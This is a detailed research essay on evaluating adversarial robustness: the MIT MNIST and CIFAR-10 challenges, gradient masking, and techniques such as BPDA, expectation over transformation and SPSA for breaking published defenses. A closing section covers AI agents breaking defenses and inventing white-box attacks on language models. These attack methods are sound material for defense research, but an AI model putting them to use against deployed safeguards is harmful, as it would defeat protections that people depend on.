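Most of these attacks are modified versions of PGD and could miss the same adversarial examples it misses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Square Attack is a more independent check because it uses no gradients, and it left the MNIST model with 88.25% accuracy.

### The lab went first

Accuracy fell only modestly partly because the white-box leaderboards started with the lab's own PGD attacks, which had already produced most of the increase in errors over FGSM. On MNIST, the final record had 836 more errors than the lab's FGSM entry, and the lab's PGD attacks account for 674 of them, about four-fifths. On CIFAR-10, a single PGD run accounts for 851 of the 1,152 additional errors, about three-quarters. If the lab had opened the MNIST leaderboard with FGSM alone, the same final record would have appeared as a fall of more than eight percentage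 points.

Defenders often tested their models less thoroughly than the MIT lab did. Defensive distillation, for example, had failed after researchers made small changes to an existing attack. Later attacks on the MIT lab's MNIST model lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points more than the lab's own attack had.

The lab left more room for improvement on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, because it ran PGD from only one starting point. Most of the outsiders' apparent progress on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard came from using ten starting points, which the lab could have done with its own code on the first day.

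### Restarts against losses

Most leading attacks on the MNIST model needed many restarts. The table shows how accuracy fell as ordinary PGD ran from more starting points. The last three rows come from Gowal and colleagues, who also tuned the attack.

| PGD attack on the secret MNIST model | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's | 100 | 1 | 92.52% |
| The lab's | 100 | 50 | 89.62% |
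| Tuned | 100 | 50 | 89.03% |
| Tuned | 1,000 | 180 | 88.49% |
| Tuned | 1,000 | 1,800 | 88.21% |

The last tenfold increase in runs fooled the model on only 28 more images. PGD probably succeeds very rarely on those images. If one run in a thousand succeeds on an image, there is an 84% chance that no run will succeed in 180 tries, and a 17% chance in 1,800. There may be other images on which only one run in a million succeeds, and these tests would miss nearly all of them.

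To compare restarts with the choice of loss, Gowal and colleagues gave two attacks the same number of runs. One was ordinary PGD. The other was MultiTargeted, which divides its runs among the nine wrong classes and so has only a ninth as many for each. They tested the lab's models and two MNIST networks that they had trained adversarially themselves:

| Network | PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
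|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's MNIST model | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| DeepMind's MNIST network, similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| DeepMind's MNIST network, much smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |
| The lab's CIFAR-10 model | 44.51% | 44.05% | not given |

On the two larger MNIST networks, spreading the runs over nine losses made the attack worse, and giving each loss nine times as many runs roughly made up for this. On the small MNIST network and on CIFAR-10, changing the loss helped immediately. Gowal and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted with a single run per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts, by which point PGD had stopped improving.

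One proposed explanation for the difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results is how close each network is to linear within the perturbation budget. The loss of a nearly linear network, such as the CIFAR-10 models, has few separate peaks, and an attack aimed at the right class reaches the highest one from nearly any starting point. The larger MNIST networks have a much more irregular loss, so an attack can get stuck whichever loss it uses and needs many starts.

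The CIFAR-10 result is also easier to trust because gradient attacks are close to optimal when a network is almost linear, as this one is. Tuned PGD and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack search in quite different ways but reached the same accuracy, and the best attacks went only half a percentage point lower. The model was never very robust, but attackers probably measured its robustness to within about a percentage point.

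### What the MNIST model does to dark pixels

The brightness thresholds mentioned earlier probably help to make the loss so irregular. Mądry and colleagues found them by inspecting the weights of the public and secret MNIST models. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, each model used only three, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

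$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta),$$

where $x$ is the pixel's brightness and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the network learned. With a positive $\alpha$, the output is zero for every pixel darker than $\beta/\alpha$. The first layer thus turns the digit into three copies, each with a different brightness threshold.

Suppose $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, so the threshold is 0.5 (the numbers are invented). With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can do the following to four pixels:

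| Original pixel | Allowed range | Filter output | Gradient of the output | Outputs within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0 | 0 | only 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The black pixel in the first row is immune, because no permitted change gets it past the threshold. This is real robustness, and it covers most of an MNIST image, since most pixels are black. In general a pixel is immune if it is darker than $\beta/\alpha-\varepsilon$. (Mądry and colleagues give the limit as $\beta-\varepsilon$, which is correct when $\alpha=1$.)

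If the other two filters also give zero at the dark grey pixel in the second row, PGD leaves that pixel unchanged, although raising it by the full 0.3 would change the output.

Random starts partly solve this problem. A start chosen uniformly between 0.00 and 0.60 puts the pixel above 0.5 one time in six, where the gradient is 2 and PGD can use it. But suppose an adversarial example needs four such pixels above 0.5, and PGD finds it only if all four start there. Each restart then has a $(1/6)^4$ chance of success, or one in 1,296. Fifty restarts would succeed about 4% of the time and 1,800 restarts about 75%. Nobody has measured how often real digits behave like this, but a few thresholds can produce the slow gains in the table of restarts in this way.

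Max-pooling adds to the difficulty, because it keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring outputs of each filter, so the gradient is zero for the other three. An attacker might be able to raise one of those three above the largest, but the gradient doesn't reflect this either.

Thresholds alone do not make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues tried building the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every test image. This is also evidence against the suspicion that the challenge model only seems robust because zero gradients keep PGD from finding adversarial examples. If thresholds were enough to do that, PGD should have failed on some images with the handmade models too.

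### A gradient-free attack in first place

When an attack without gradients beats attacks that use them, the usual diagnosis is gradient masking. Square Attack, a gradient-free attack, took the lead on the MNIST leaderboard on 14 January 2020 and kept it for about a month. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues report in *Square Attack* that they allowed 50 runs of 20,000 queries each against the MNIST model, or up to a million queries per image.

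Square Attack changes pixels by the full budget, so it can move the dark grey pixel above from 0.30 to 0.60 in one step, crossing the threshold.

Its lead was only seven images, and the tuned PGD attack missing from the leaderboard was already four images better. The amount of computation each attack used is more informative. Computing one gradient takes about as much work as a few queries and shows how the loss responds to each of the 784 pixels, so using gradients should save an enormous amount of computation. Yet a million queries without gradients did about as well as 1.8 million gradient computations. The MNIST model's gradients evidently contained little useful information on the images that were hardest to attack.

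The same seems true of other robust MNIST networks. On one trained with TRADES, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack at the time. In the later AutoAttack paper, Square Attack outperformed the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models tested.

Masking in the lab's model becomes obvious under a different limit on the attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 2.5. PGD then reduced accuracy to 69.2% with one run, 51.3% with 10 and 36.0% with 100, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

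Within the contest's rules, the attacks probably missed few adversarial examples. The MNIST model masks its gradients, so attackers needed far more computation, but PGD's results had nearly levelled off by 1,800 runs. Square Attack, which has different weaknesses from PGD, ended within a few images of it. Their results would be unlikely to match so closely if many adversarial examples were still within reach.

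### Did enough people try?

The contests had few visible participants. The twelve outside entries on the white-box MNIST leaderboard came from nine people in just over three years, and the first arrived six and a half months after the leaderboard opened. The contest page, *mnist challenge* (2017), mentions no prize, but an attacker could gain a place on the leaderboard and a result to report in a paper.

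That reward may have encouraged small improvements. A new method needed to beat the previous record by only one image to take first place, and several beat it by little more than that. Researchers also had little reason to submit results that didn't promote their own methods. This may be why Gowal and colleagues entered MultiTargeted at 88.36% even though their tuned version of ordinary PGD did better.

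The leaderboards understate how many people tried, though, because they generally omitted attacks that set no record. Attackers could also download the models after 2017 and test them without telling the lab. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the lab's model as a standard benchmark for adversarial attacks, which researchers had tried to beat in many papers without any limit on computation.

Low turnout explains the modest drop more convincingly in the transfer phase than in the white-box phase. Nobody outside the lab appeared on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in the transfer phase. In the white-box phase, a handful of well-equipped groups searched hard, and the later ones gained very little. More entrants using similar methods would probably have fooled the model on a few dozen more images. Failed attacks cannot rule out that someone with a very different idea could have fooled it on hundreds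 more.

### What proofs can settle

A proof can answer this question, at least for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and ReLU constraints. Given an image and a distance $\delta$, it either proves that no adversarial example lies within $\delta$ of the image or produces one.

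The search for the smallest distance works by halving. If an ordinary attack has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.18, the smallest distance is between 0 and 0.18. Reluplex then checks whether an example exists within 0.09. If it finds one, the new range is 0 to 0.09, and if it proves there is none, the new range is 0.09 to 0.18. Eight such checks narrow the range to less than 0.001, the precision that Carlini, Katz and colleagues used.

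This was feasible only for a tiny network, so they used one with three layers of 24 units that classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They trained one copy in the ordinary way and another with the MIT lab's method. They then took ten test images and, on each network, searched for the nearest example of each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 90 searches per network. Within the time allowed, 38 searches finished on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one.

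On the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. These examples were further away on average regardless of the attack used to find them, so the network had not just learned to defeat the attacks used in training. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the nearest example closer, by 12.8% on average.

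The result is much weaker evidence about robustness at the challenge's budget of 0.3. The average distance was 0.165, so an attacker with the full budget could still have succeeded on many of those images. This fits the lab's finding that small networks have too little capacity to be both accurate and robust at 0.3.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues also measured how close an iterative gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner came to finding the nearest adversarial example. The distances it found were about 12% too large on the ordinary network and 11% too large on the adversarially trained one. They saw this as support for the first-order conjecture, and the similar errors suggest that training hadn't made the second network especially hard for gradient attacks. On one digit, a 9, the distance was between 21% and 47% too large because gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial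 example and then settled on one farther away. A small push in the right direction fixed this, but random pushes did not help much, so random restarts may not have helped either.

The effect of a 12% error in distance depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example close to the edge of the budget. On the lab's MNIST model, accuracy under PGD drops sharply just beyond 0.3. For many images, therefore, PGD finds adversarial examples only slightly outside the budget, and a better attack might find some slightly inside it. The thresholds offer a more reassuring explanation. If a threshold lies just above 0.3, no black pixel can cross it within the budget, but every black pixel can once the budget is slightly larger. In that case the sudden drop is due to the network rather than to weak attacks.

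### From tiny networks to the challenge models

Exact proofs become very slow as networks grow. Every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative within the budget splits the problem into two cases, so 100 such units give up to $2^{100}$ combinations. The MNIST challenge model has 1,024 units in its last hidden layer alone. Neither challenge model seems to have a published certified accuracy at its full budget, but researchers have verified several networks trained the same way.

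Early attempts at verification mostly showed the limits of the verifiers. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018), which Madry co-wrote, applied an exact verifier to an adversarially trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.1, a third of the challenge's. With an hour per image, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19 of the first 100 images. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) used a faster, approximate method and could not certify adversarially trained networks on any image. A certified accuracy of zero is compatible with any true accuracy, so such results are not evidence against the networks.

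When verifiers succeed, they can measure how much PGD misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports results for a PGD-trained convolutional network on MNIST with a budget of 0.1. The network's accuracy under PGD was 95.90%. The exact search found adversarial examples for more images, lowering the upper bound on robust accuracy to 95.79%, and proved robustness for 92.79%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 11 and at most 311 of 10,000 images.

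For a budget of 0.3, the best evidence comes from a PGD-trained MNIST network, smaller than the challenge model, that several groups have used to compare their verifiers:

| Work | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) | 43.4% | 80.0% |
| *Beta-CROWN* (2021) | 70.5% | 76.5% |
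| *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) | 75.5% | 76.5% |

In 2020, this network's true accuracy under attack could have been anywhere in a range of more than 36 percentage points. Five years later, the range was one point wide. Nearly all of the narrowing came from better proofs. The accuracy measured with actual attacks changed little, and part of that change may be due to different samples of test images. So attacks had already given a nearly correct estimate for this network in 2020, at the same perturbation budget as in the MNIST challenge.

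On a second MNIST network, by contrast, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by more than ten points. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues trained this network, also for a budget of 0.3, with extra terms that made it easier to verify. It scored 92.05% under PGD, but the exact verifier showed that its true robust accuracy was between 80.68% and 81.70%. The changes to training may have made the gradients less useful, and attackers never searched this network as heavily as the challenge model. Even so, a good PGD score on MNIST at 0.3 can be far above the true robust accuracy.

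The challenge model probably lies between these two cases. Gowal and colleagues found that their much smaller MNIST network behaved more linearly than the lab's, which may be why attacks on small networks come so close to the true accuracy. A single PGD run overestimated the robustness of the lab's model by at least 4.5 points, and years of restarts and new methods have since lowered the estimate by that much. The true accuracy is probably somewhat below 88.00%, but nobody can say by how much without a proof.

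On CIFAR-10, proofs cover networks or budgets much further from the challenge's. The 2020 paper in the table also tested a small PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at the challenge's budget of 8. The network classified only 46.9% of unaltered images correctly and 30.6% under PGD, and the paper proved it robust on 18.0%. Verifiers have had to use far smaller budgets for large residual networks. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) certified a PGD-trained ResNet18 on 648 of 823 candidate images, but with a budget of 1/500 of the brightness range, about a sixteenth of the challenge's budget.

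## How did other defenses fare under attacks of the same strength?

Without a proof of robustness, one way to judge a small drop in accuracy is to compare it with what similar attacks do to other defenses. From 2018 onwards, a few research groups attacked many other defenses with PGD and its variants, often at the same perturbation limits as the challenges. Most of those defenses lost nearly all the robustness their designers had measured, but PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did not.

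### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The MIT lab's paper appeared at the same conference, so PGD adversarial training was one of the nine. Where designers had combined their idea with adversarial training, the table gives the idea alone:

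| Defense | What it does | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 47% |
| PixelDefend | swaps the image for a nearby one that a generative model finds more probable | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags images whose distances to their neighbours are unusual | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5% |
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0% |
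| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on examples built against an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 15% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 8 | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | root-mean-square limit | 0% |
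| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with the closest one a generator can produce | MNIST | root-mean-square limit | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking in seven of the nine defenses they examined. They broke six of those completely and Defense-GAN partially. The other two both train on adversarial examples, and the attacks could not push their accuracy below the claimed figures. For cascade adversarial training, this was mainly because the claimed accuracy was so low. Its designers reported 16% at a perturbation budget where PGD adversarial training keeps more than 70%.

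Local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the seven, may not belong on the list. The researchers who proposed it told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense, although their paper presented it as a detector that was hard to evade.

### Getting a useful gradient back

Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design, and described three causes. The simplest is an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding.

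As an example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier takes a single pixel $u$ as input and gives the correct class a margin of $2u-0.7$, so it makes a mistake when $u$ is below 0.35. A defender adds a step that rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. The original pixel is 0.52, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.2.

Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5, so a tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the margin. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD stays at 0.52. A random start helps only if it lands on an adversarial example. An adversarial example still exists, because a pixel at 0.32 rounds to 0.3, where the margin is −0.1.

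The attacker can get around this by running the real defense forwards and pretending, only when computing the gradient, that rounding leaves its input unchanged. The gradient is then 2 everywhere, and PGD lowers the pixel by its step size, here 0.04:

| Step | Pixel | After rounding | Margin | True gradient | Gradient used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
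| 2 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.3 | −0.1 | – | – |

Three of the five steps don't change the margin at all, but the attack still succeeds. For a classifier $f$ behind a preprocessing step $g$, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Treating $g(x)$ as $x$ works when the two are close, as with rounding or JPEG compression. For other operations, the attacker needs a different approximation. For thermometer encoding, where a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The approximation must be used only to compute the gradient. When they also used it in the forward pass, the attack was much weaker or failed.

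Randomness is another cause. If a defense switches off random units, each run gives a different gradient, and a step that helps against one run may hurt against the next. The remedy, called expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over several random draws $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Averaging the gradient over several runs helps an attacker get past a randomized defense. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of all runs and −1 in the other half, its average is +1, so the attacker should increase the pixel. An attacker who looks at one run gets the direction wrong half the time, but the average of ten runs has the right sign about 95% of the time. Averaging ten runs per step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning. The designers of random resizing and padding had dismissed averaging over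 many random choices as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues computed such an average and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten out of ten runs.

The last cause is a very long computation. Defense-GAN has a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a digit. Given an image, the defense searches for the $z$ whose digit is closest to it, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. An attacker who differentiates through every step of that search gets a gradient that vanishes or explodes, as in an extremely deep network. Reparameterization avoids the search by having the attacker look directly for a $z$ such that $G(z)$ is close to the original image but misclassified. Given this $G(z)$ as input, a perfect search would return it unchanged, so the defense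 would have no effect.

Athalye and colleagues found such images, so the idea behind Defense-GAN gives no protection. In practice, its search is imperfect and alters even these images, which makes this attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, giving the 55% in the table. That figure probably overstates how well the defense works.

### Attacks that need no gradient

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reached similar conclusions at the same time with different tools. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, they define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true error and the error the attack reveals.

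To measure the gap, they used an old optimization method called SPSA, which estimates a gradient by comparing outputs. It moves every pixel up or down at random by a small amount $\delta$, does the reverse, and compares the two losses. With random signs $v$, one estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v,$$

and the attack averages many of them. In the rounding example, $\delta=0.05$ compares 0.57 with 0.47. They round to 0.6 and 0.5, the margins are 0.5 and 0.3, and the estimated slope is 2, the same value that BPDA supplied.

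SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, from 75% under the strongest type of attack in its original evaluation. At a budget of 2, it reduced accuracy on ImageNet with the JPEG compression defense from 15% to 0%. Uesato and colleagues also trained a network with PGD using the MIT lab's method. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% under a gradient attack and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed for only 0.2% of images.

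Some of the defenses could be broken without a special attack. A denoising network had won the defense track of a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. Its designers had tested it with adversarial examples built against the undefended classifier, and it kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet in the DeepMind replication. But the denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, and when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

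### Adversarial logit pairing

The defenses above that collapsed all added something to the classifier or changed how it handled its input. Adversarial logit pairing changed only the training, and closely resembled the MIT lab's method. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow introduced it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), and reported the best white-box accuracy on ImageNet at the time. They reported 27.9% accuracy against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class at a budget of 16, compared with 1.5% for PGD adversarial training.

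The method adds a penalty when a network gives different logits to an image and its attacked version. As Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that the training attack finds, $D$ measures the distance between two sets of logits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

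Engstrom and his co-authors first ran the designers' own evaluation code, and found that increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The defense made attacks take more steps per image than on an undefended network, but did not make them less successful.

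Longer attacks had far less effect on the CIFAR-10 challenge model, whose accuracy fell by about 2.5 points when PGD used 9,000 times as much computation.

Engstrom and colleagues point to two departures from the MIT lab's objective. The lab trained only on attacked images, while logit pairing also keeps the loss low on unaltered ones. The training attack in logit pairing also aimed for a chosen wrong class instead of looking for the perturbation with the highest loss. When they plotted the loss around test images, they found that it was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network and unusually low close to the original image. Training may have caused this directly, because the penalty depends only on the perturbation that the training attack finds, and a network can reduce it by making that attack stall near its starting point.

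The designers accepted the result for the models they had released, but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. So 27.9% and 0.6% may describe different networks. The 1.5% for PGD adversarial training suggests that the lab's method had not worked on ImageNet at this budget either.

### Thirteen more in 2020

By 2020 nearly all designers ran attacks meant for their own defense, so one might expect their figures to hold up better. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, and circumvented all of them. Several had results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8, which allows a direct comparison with the challenge:

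| Defense | Under earlier attacks | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup Inference, on an adversarially trained network | about 57% | 43.9% |

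The new attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. An ensemble of diverse networks had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of about 2.5. Tripling the attack's step size lowered this to 26%. Running 50 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. With three repeats, accuracy fell to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

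K-Winners-Take-All took more work to attack because it was designed to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps around and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to which direction to go in. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step.

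Adversarial training alone would have done better than most of the combinations in the table. The same network architecture that kept 32% accuracy with ME-Net keeps more than 40% without it. Mixup Inference added almost nothing to the 42.5% accuracy of the network it was applied to. Athalye and colleagues had found the same with thermometer encoding. Its designers reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, but a BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone.

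This happens because the attack used in training also has to get through the added component. If the component masks the gradient, the attack produces weak examples and the network learns to resist only those, which is much the same way FGSM training failed.

### Defenses broken since 2024

Some recent failures repeat the older ones almost exactly. SABRE, a defense that cleans up an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke it four times, as the designers revised their code after each attack:

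1. The original evaluation used BPDA although the defense already had a usable gradient, and the stand-in was worse than the real thing. Removing it left 0% accuracy.
2. The designers added a rounding step with a smoothed derivative, but an error made the derivative point away from adversarial examples. With BPDA in the right place, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
3. The next version rounded its inputs to eight levels with no smoothing. The gradient was exactly zero, as in the example above, and PGD appeared to leave 90% accuracy. Carlini ignored the rounding during the attack, restored it for the final test, and again got 0%.
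4. In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. He reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The SABRE paper reported about 30% accuracy for PGD adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the MNIST challenge leaderboard had shown close to 90% for years. Anyone familiar with the challenge could have spotted a problem from this gap before running any code.

The other prominent case came with better evidence. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the answers from many layers of the network. Unbounded attacks on it produced pictures that looked like the target class, which is usual for robust models, and it held up against AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything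 Everywhere" Defense*, found that the rule for combining the answers masked the gradient. Their attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 shows how much each correction contributed:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the answers, transferred to the real model | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |

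These figures come from only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Fort found a mistake in the first version of the attack. It ran in several stages and measured the budget afresh at each one, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images to a file and checking them with a separate script, as the MIT lab had done for every entry since 2017.

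Diffusion purifiers are the hardest current defenses to evaluate. They add noise to an image, then remove the noise and the perturbation together with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. This computation is random and very long. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers because they noticeably change even an unaltered image, while JPEG compression and simple filters hardly do. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack with a neural network as the stand-in left a purifier with 69% accuracy at a budget of 8. A different attack had left 42.15% at half that budget, so the 69% reflected only the weakness of the neural-network attack.

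*ADBM* (2024) reports that earlier tests of DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, were insufficient, and instead uses the full gradient with heavy averaging. This takes so much computation that the true robustness of such defenses is less certain than that of the challenge models. Some designers still treat the difficulty of computing gradients as an advantage. For example, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a step that stops gradients from reaching the attacker, and counts the resulting rise in white-box accuracy as robustness.

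JPEG compression failed as a defense in 2018, but *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests it again to protect AI agents that read web pages as images. With compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defense and 8.3% against one who did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how defenses for language models have also done worse against attackers who know about them.

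### Can AI agents break defenses?

Most of these attacks needed an expert to read the code and find the weak part. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could replace that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can do it. The agents were given 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 teaching exercises, in which researchers had rewritten known defenses to be easy to read. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the limits on how much an attack could change an image were the same as in the challenges. A defense counted as broken if an agent lowered its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

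An agent had to get the defense running, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then implement PGD. In the first version of the study, the best single agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published defenses, respectively. It often failed to convert complicated code or to find a differentiable substitute for an operation that blocked the gradient. When the gradient existed but did not give a useful direction for the attack, the agent never found a fix. Giving agents the paper that described how to break a defense did not help much.

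Newer models did better within months. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, and a group of agents together broke 37%. The group reached 87% on the exercises. This gap suggests that messy research code was a bigger obstacle than the ideas behind the attacks.

Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% on the benchmark, because it includes adversarial training. By the benchmark's standard, the CIFAR-10 challenge model would probably count as narrowly unbroken, since the best published attack left it with 44.00% accuracy, slightly more than half of its roughly 87% clean accuracy.

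These scores are for 2025 models, so they understate what agents can do now. By 2026, agents were also inventing attack algorithms. In *Claudini*, coding agents that could test their ideas against a library of more than 30 existing methods found stronger white-box attacks on language models. This weakens the case that attacks need a human designer. Tramèr and his co-authors were thinking of fixed tools that run the same attacks on every defense, whereas an agent can read a defense and write an attack for it.

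### What the survivors have in common

PGD adversarial training produces an ordinary network, with no rounding, randomization or loop, so a PGD attack can follow its real gradient. That alone doesn't make a defense hold up, since networks trained with FGSM or logit pairing are ordinary too. The lab's method differs from those two in that its training attack came close to the worst case, and stronger attacks later found little that it had missed.

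Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an evaluation has gone wrong, and the lab had checked for all of them. On CIFAR-10, PGD-trained networks pass where broken defenses failed:

| What should happen | A defense that failed | PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | SABRE was more accurate under 100 PGD steps than under FGSM | 55.55% under FGSM, 47.04% under PGD |
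| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training: 80% white-box, 67% transfer | 47.04% white-box, 63.39% transfer |
| Gradients beat gradient-free search | PixelDefend: 75% in the original type of test, 10% under SPSA | 47% under a gradient attack, 51% under SPSA |

Another sign of masking is accuracy that stays high when the attack budget is extremely large. The designers of the error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey, but they took the curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against masking. The MNIST challenge model fails some of these tests because of its brightness thresholds.

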